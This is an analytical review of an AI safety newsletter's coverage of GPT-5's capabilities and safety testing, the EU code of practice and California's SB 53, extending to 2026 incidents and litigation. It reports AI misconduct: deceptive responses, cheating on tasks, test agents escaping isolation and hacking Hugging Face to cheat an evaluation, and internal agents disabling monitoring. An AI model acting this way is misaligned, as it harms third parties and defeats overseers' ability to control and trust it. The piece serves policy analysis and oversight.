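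The scoring system takes ten broad abilities from a theory that psychologists developed from human intelligence tests, and gives each a maximum of 10 points, divided among its parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding other people's mental states, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 scored 7, losing two points on induction and the one for adaptation. Testers judge by hand whether a model can do the tasks, then add up the points for the total.

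| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained came from seeing and hearing, which fits Katzke's idea of a consolidation. But 13 came from mathematics and reasoning, where GPT-5 was much better at tasks GPT-4 had already attempted.

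The breakdown of GPT-5's scores is more informative than the total, which depends heavily on weighting the scores equally and adding them up. A person who couldn't form new memories would struggle in almost every job, but the same deficit lowers GPT-5's total by only 10 points. Averaging the scores in a way that penalises imbalance brings GPT-5 down to about 24 percent.

The newsletter didn't disclose that CAIS had a stake in this scale and in some of the benchmarks in issue 61. Issue 64 introduced the paper as the work of "a large group of people in AI", naming Hendrycks first, without mentioning that he directs CAIS. Issue 61 cited Humanity's Last Exam without mentioning that CAIS helped build it. It also reported that GPT-5 led "a new benchmark" of long text-based games. This appears to be TextQuests, which Hendrycks and three CAIS colleagues had just released.

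A year later, the newsletter was still inconsistent about disclosing the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) role in the benchmarks it cited. *AISN #77*, from July 2026, credits CAIS with a benchmark of political manipulation but cites Humanity's Last Exam without crediting CAIS. The harm is probably small, since CAIS gains from attention to its tests whichever company does best on them, but a disclosure would have been easy to add.

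### Progress since GPT-5

Katzke expected improvements to arrive continually, "not in big jumps every two years". He also thought ChatGPT still lacked the agency to be broadly useful in the economy, and that agents might need better visual reasoning and a long-term memory for lessons from past tasks.

New models kept arriving, and OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6 by July 2026, eleven months after GPT-5. GPT-5.6 scored 45.5 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 46.8 percent, compared with 24.8 percent for GPT-5. The comparison is loose because the newsletter didn't say whether the newer models used tools. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. By May it was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, seven times GPT-5's.

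One measure does show something like a jump. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

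The number may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If that's right, OpenAI's pretraining improved in one big jump, contrary to Katzke's forecast, even though users saw a steady stream of new models.

It would also mean that the sceptics of 2025 were partly right. Pretraining at OpenAI was improving slowly, and GPT-5's fast model was an update of GPT-4o, but the sceptics mistook this for a slowdown in AI as a whole. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example: GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored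 127 on a scale of capability and o3 scored 149.

According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad indices of capability show no break matching the acceleration. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

Katzke's forecast about agents is harder to test, because he didn't define "broadly economically useful". He was right about agents' weaknesses in 2025. METR noted that agents which could solve hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. The AGI paper gave GPT-5 zero for both visual reasoning and storing memories, but it isn't independent support because it came from the same organisation as the forecast.

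But agents then became very useful in work that depends little on vision. By July 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI, and Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old mathematics problem. Software and mathematics are easier than most work in one respect, because a computer can often check the answer. Katzke may still be right about jobs that depend on sight and months of experience, but he seems to have underestimated how much agents could do without either.

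### The safety testing that issue 61 left out

Katzke wrote nothing about GPT-5's safety testing apart from hallucination rates. This is a strange omission in an AI safety newsletter, especially since he had covered ChatGPT agent's system card in some detail two weeks earlier.

OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as a "high" biological and chemical risk, as it had ChatGPT agent. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution. Testers, including CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, spent 5,000 hours looking for ways to misuse the model. Earlier models mostly either answered risky questions or refused them, but OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely could, such as a general answer about virology without laboratory details.

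OpenAI also tested for deception. When asked about images that OpenAI had removed, o3 confidently described them anyway 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. In conversations typical of ChatGPT, OpenAI found deception in 2.1 percent of GPT-5's reasoning responses, down from 4.8 percent for o3. That is a clear improvement, but about one deceptive response in fifty is still a lot for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

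Before GPT-5's release, METR assessed whether the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, survive and copy itself outside human control, or sabotage work at an AI lab. It found the tenfold speed-up and survival outside human control very unlikely, both for GPT-5 and for modestly improved versions. METR also used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. The review did find many cases of cheating on tasks. METR's conclusions rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had trained the model.

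## California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice

OpenAI decided for itself which safety tests to run on GPT-5 and how much to publish about them. In the summer of 2025, lawmakers in the European Union and California were working on rules that would make some of this testing and disclosure compulsory. The EU was further along. Its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but doesn't specify how. On 10 July 2025, about three weeks before those duties took effect, the EU published a code of practice describing how developers could meet these requirements.

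The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the handful of companies whose models exceed the Act's computing threshold. Katzke explained how the chapter works in issue 59 of the newsletter. Before a major decision, such as releasing a model, a company identifies the risks it might pose, paying special attention to weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It then analyses each risk, for example by testing the model, and may have to bring in outside evaluators if the model looks riskier than those already on the EU market. If the company decides the risks are unacceptable, it has to add safeguards before going ahead. After release, it must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents within days.

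Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. Katzke expected them to sign because regulators would assume that a company following the code was also following the law. That slightly overstates the benefit, because the Act lets companies rely on the code to demonstrate compliance but reserves the formal presumption of compliance for official European standards. Signing is still easier than persuading a regulator that some other method is good enough.

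### Was the European code enough?

Katzke thought similar American legislation might no longer be a priority if the leading companies followed the code. A good argument for this view is that a developer usually sells the same model in the US and the EU, so Americans benefit from the tests it runs for EU regulators. The EU can also impose much larger fines than any American state has attempted. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

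Within days of Katzke's prediction, on 18 July 2025, Meta refused to sign the code, complaining that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta still had to comply with the Act, so its refusal weakens Katzke's prediction more than his legal reasoning. The enforcement timing weakens both, because the Commission couldn't fine anyone during the first year that the duties applied.

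The code also leaves gaps that an American law could fill. Companies send their full safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but they only have to publish summaries, and only where that helps manage the risks. The Act itself generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though some problems began at that stage.

Ten weeks after issue 59, Katzke devoted all of issue 63's analysis to California's SB 53. He wrote that governments "need frontier developers to disclose" what their systems can do and how they manage catastrophic risk. The two issues don't flatly contradict each other, since a bill can be worth covering without being a top priority. But a reader of issue 63 would be unlikely to conclude that Europe had made American legislation much less important.

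### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing unreasonably risky ones. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the state debate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people would use them.

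Newsom then convened a working group of AI experts. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. SB 53 was already before the legislature, but it mainly covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was adding transparency duties based on the report.

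The bill lost some votes because of the additions. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the state Senate had passed the narrower version 37-0 in May. The Assembly passed the expanded version 59-7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to it 29-8 on 13 September. Newsom signed it on 29 September, a year to the day after his veto.

Katzke wrote that the bill passed on 17 September, but the legislature took no action on it that day. The mistake doesn't affect his analysis. Newsom hadn't yet signed the bill when issue 63 came out. Katzke thought it had a better chance than SB 1047 because it required only transparency and followed the recommendations of Newsom's own working group.

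### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The duties below come from the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
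|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Report with each new model | Basic facts, such as release date, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Internal use of models | No duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
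| False statements | None about catastrophic risk | Also none about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation | Also an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Reports due within fifteen days go to California's Office of Emergency Services, while urgent ones go to the appropriate authority, which might be the police. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation.

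In issue 63, the Center for AI Safety listed all of these as duties of "frontier developers" and left out the revenue threshold. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* made the opposite mistake, reporting that only companies with more than $500 million in revenue must comply. The distinction matters most for well-funded startups, which may train enormous models long before they have much revenue. Such a company would have to report incidents but would face no civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to do so.

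The whistleblower rules are also narrow, covering only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had reduced the group. As Katzke pointed out, older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of law. But neither law protects an engineer on another team who reports a serious danger that isn't illegal.

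### What counts as a catastrophe

Most of these duties depend on the phrase "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
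- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a developer's tests show that its model could break into a hospital network and disable equipment without anyone directing it. The law treats the risk as catastrophic if the developer can foresee one attack killing or seriously injuring 60 patients, but not if it can foresee only 40 such casualties, unless the attack could also destroy more than $1 billion of property. Two separate attacks that each harmed 40 people wouldn't qualify either, although a court might have to decide whether they were really separate. A $5 billion fall in the hospital company's share price wouldn't count as property damage, because the law excludes losses in the value of equity.

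A large developer has to plan for this risk in advance, but it usually has to report an incident only after real harm. Katzke described reportable incidents as including "harms resulting from" unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of an agent. In the enacted text, those events count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Readers of issue 63 could reasonably have expected the reporting duty to cover an AI agent that escaped and hacked another company.

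### The case for and against the law

Supporters of SB 53 saw it as a sound first step. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would prefer federal rules but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which Scott Singer and twelve co-writers prepared for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the fullest defence. It argues that regulating AI too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. It says SB 53 gets companies to produce the evidence needed to write better laws, but lets them work out the technical methods. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, similarly calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

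The Carnegie report isn't neutral. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group behind SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the state office that receives the incident reports. Even so, they call the law only a "critical first step" and want California to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

Critics thought lawmakers had given away too much. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that they traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the final one has no audits at all. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that this leaves no systematic way to check whether companies follow their own frameworks. The state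 would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, Brad Carson's group.)

OpenAI and industry groups argued in 2025 that state rules were a burden and that Washington should set any standard. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, opposed any AI law that could drive startups out of the state (김, 2026, *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?*). He also proposed that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. His reasoning was close to Katzke's in issue 59, but he was writing for a company that wanted fewer American rules.

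The burden of SB 53 itself looks light. The largest developers were mostly publishing frameworks already, and smaller ones have to post a page of basic facts with each model. Wiener and his colleagues also addressed part of the objection about conflicting rules. SB 53 overrides city and county rules on the same subject, and the state can accept federal incident reports in place of its own if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. The industry's better argument was that other states might pass conflicting laws, but New York and Illinois went on to pass similar ones.

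The remaining dispute is between people who think disclosure is a useful start and people who think it's too weak. Who is right depends a lot on whether the duty to disclose covers the problems that occur in practice.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after.

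SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the incident. According to Pho, the state said it fell below the law's threshold. Nobody had died or been injured, and there was no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion. The behaviour was almost exactly what Wiener and his colleagues had in mind, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers both unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control. But the law doesn't require companies to report such behaviour until the consequences are severe.

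Even if no one is injured, a company must also report a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke that behaviour are exempt. The break-in arguably qualified, because although the agents were in a test, OpenAI presumably hadn't designed it to see whether they would escape. It is less clear whether escaping counts as deception.

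Wiener responded that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. It would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. These included a model acting autonomously when no user had asked it to, so he's probably right that the bill would have covered the break-in. It's much less clear that the bill would have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI had believed that the environment was secure.

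Some of SB 53's duties apply even without an incident, and one of them may have affected OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published the framework that the law requires. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU code emphasises the same four risks, which is decent evidence for Katzke's view that the code would influence companies well beyond Europe.

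Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of those tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged at least three violations. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and pointed to tests under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project said doesn't assess loss of control.

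The accusation looks serious because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But if each release counts as one violation, the maximum penalty for all three is $3 million. The episode supports both sides of the argument about disclosure. Outsiders could check OpenAI's conduct only because the law had made it publish a commitment, but the checking was left to them, as ARI had predicted.

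### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It was the first major AI developer to do so, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

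Some people suspected a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the technology executive Darren Kimura's point that OpenAI may be able to absorb costs that smaller competitors can't. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The burden on smaller competitors is a reason to limit the new duties to the largest developers, but not much of a reason to exempt models in testing.

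A bigger weakness is how narrowly OpenAI defined a serious incident. The model's conduct would have to be capable of bypassing a third party's security and compromising that party's confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face break-in very well, but it would exclude a case that OpenAI reported in October. Agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, but the only security they bypassed was OpenAI's own.

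The request came ten days before the end of the legislature's session. The Carnegie report was still calling for fuller incident reporting in November, which suggests that lawmakers had not amended SB 53 to close the gap. Newsom instead issued an order under his own powers. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. SB 53 also requires the state's technology department to recommend updated definitions by 1 January 2027. That review covers the definitions that determine which models and companies fall under the law, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

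New York's law, the RAISE Act, is similar to SB 53 but somewhat stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Under their agreement, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's financial regulator oversees the companies. The shorter deadline is an improvement, but it helps only with events that the law counts as incidents.

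### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in. The suit's two main claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance under state law by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety and security were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

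Boone's account doesn't mention SB 53, and it is unclear whether the complaint also relies on it. Bonta had good reasons to use public nuisance law, which has no threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion. It also lets him seek much more than SB 53's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. Wiener and his colleagues allowed for such suits by providing that SB 53's duties add to those under other laws.

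OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The first point is a weak defence if the safeguards were inadequate, though it may be a fair complaint about Bonta's choice of defendant. Bonta will also have to show that a break-in at one private company harmed or threatened the public at large. If he can, California will have applied a much older and vaguer law to the incident than the one it wrote for frontier AI.
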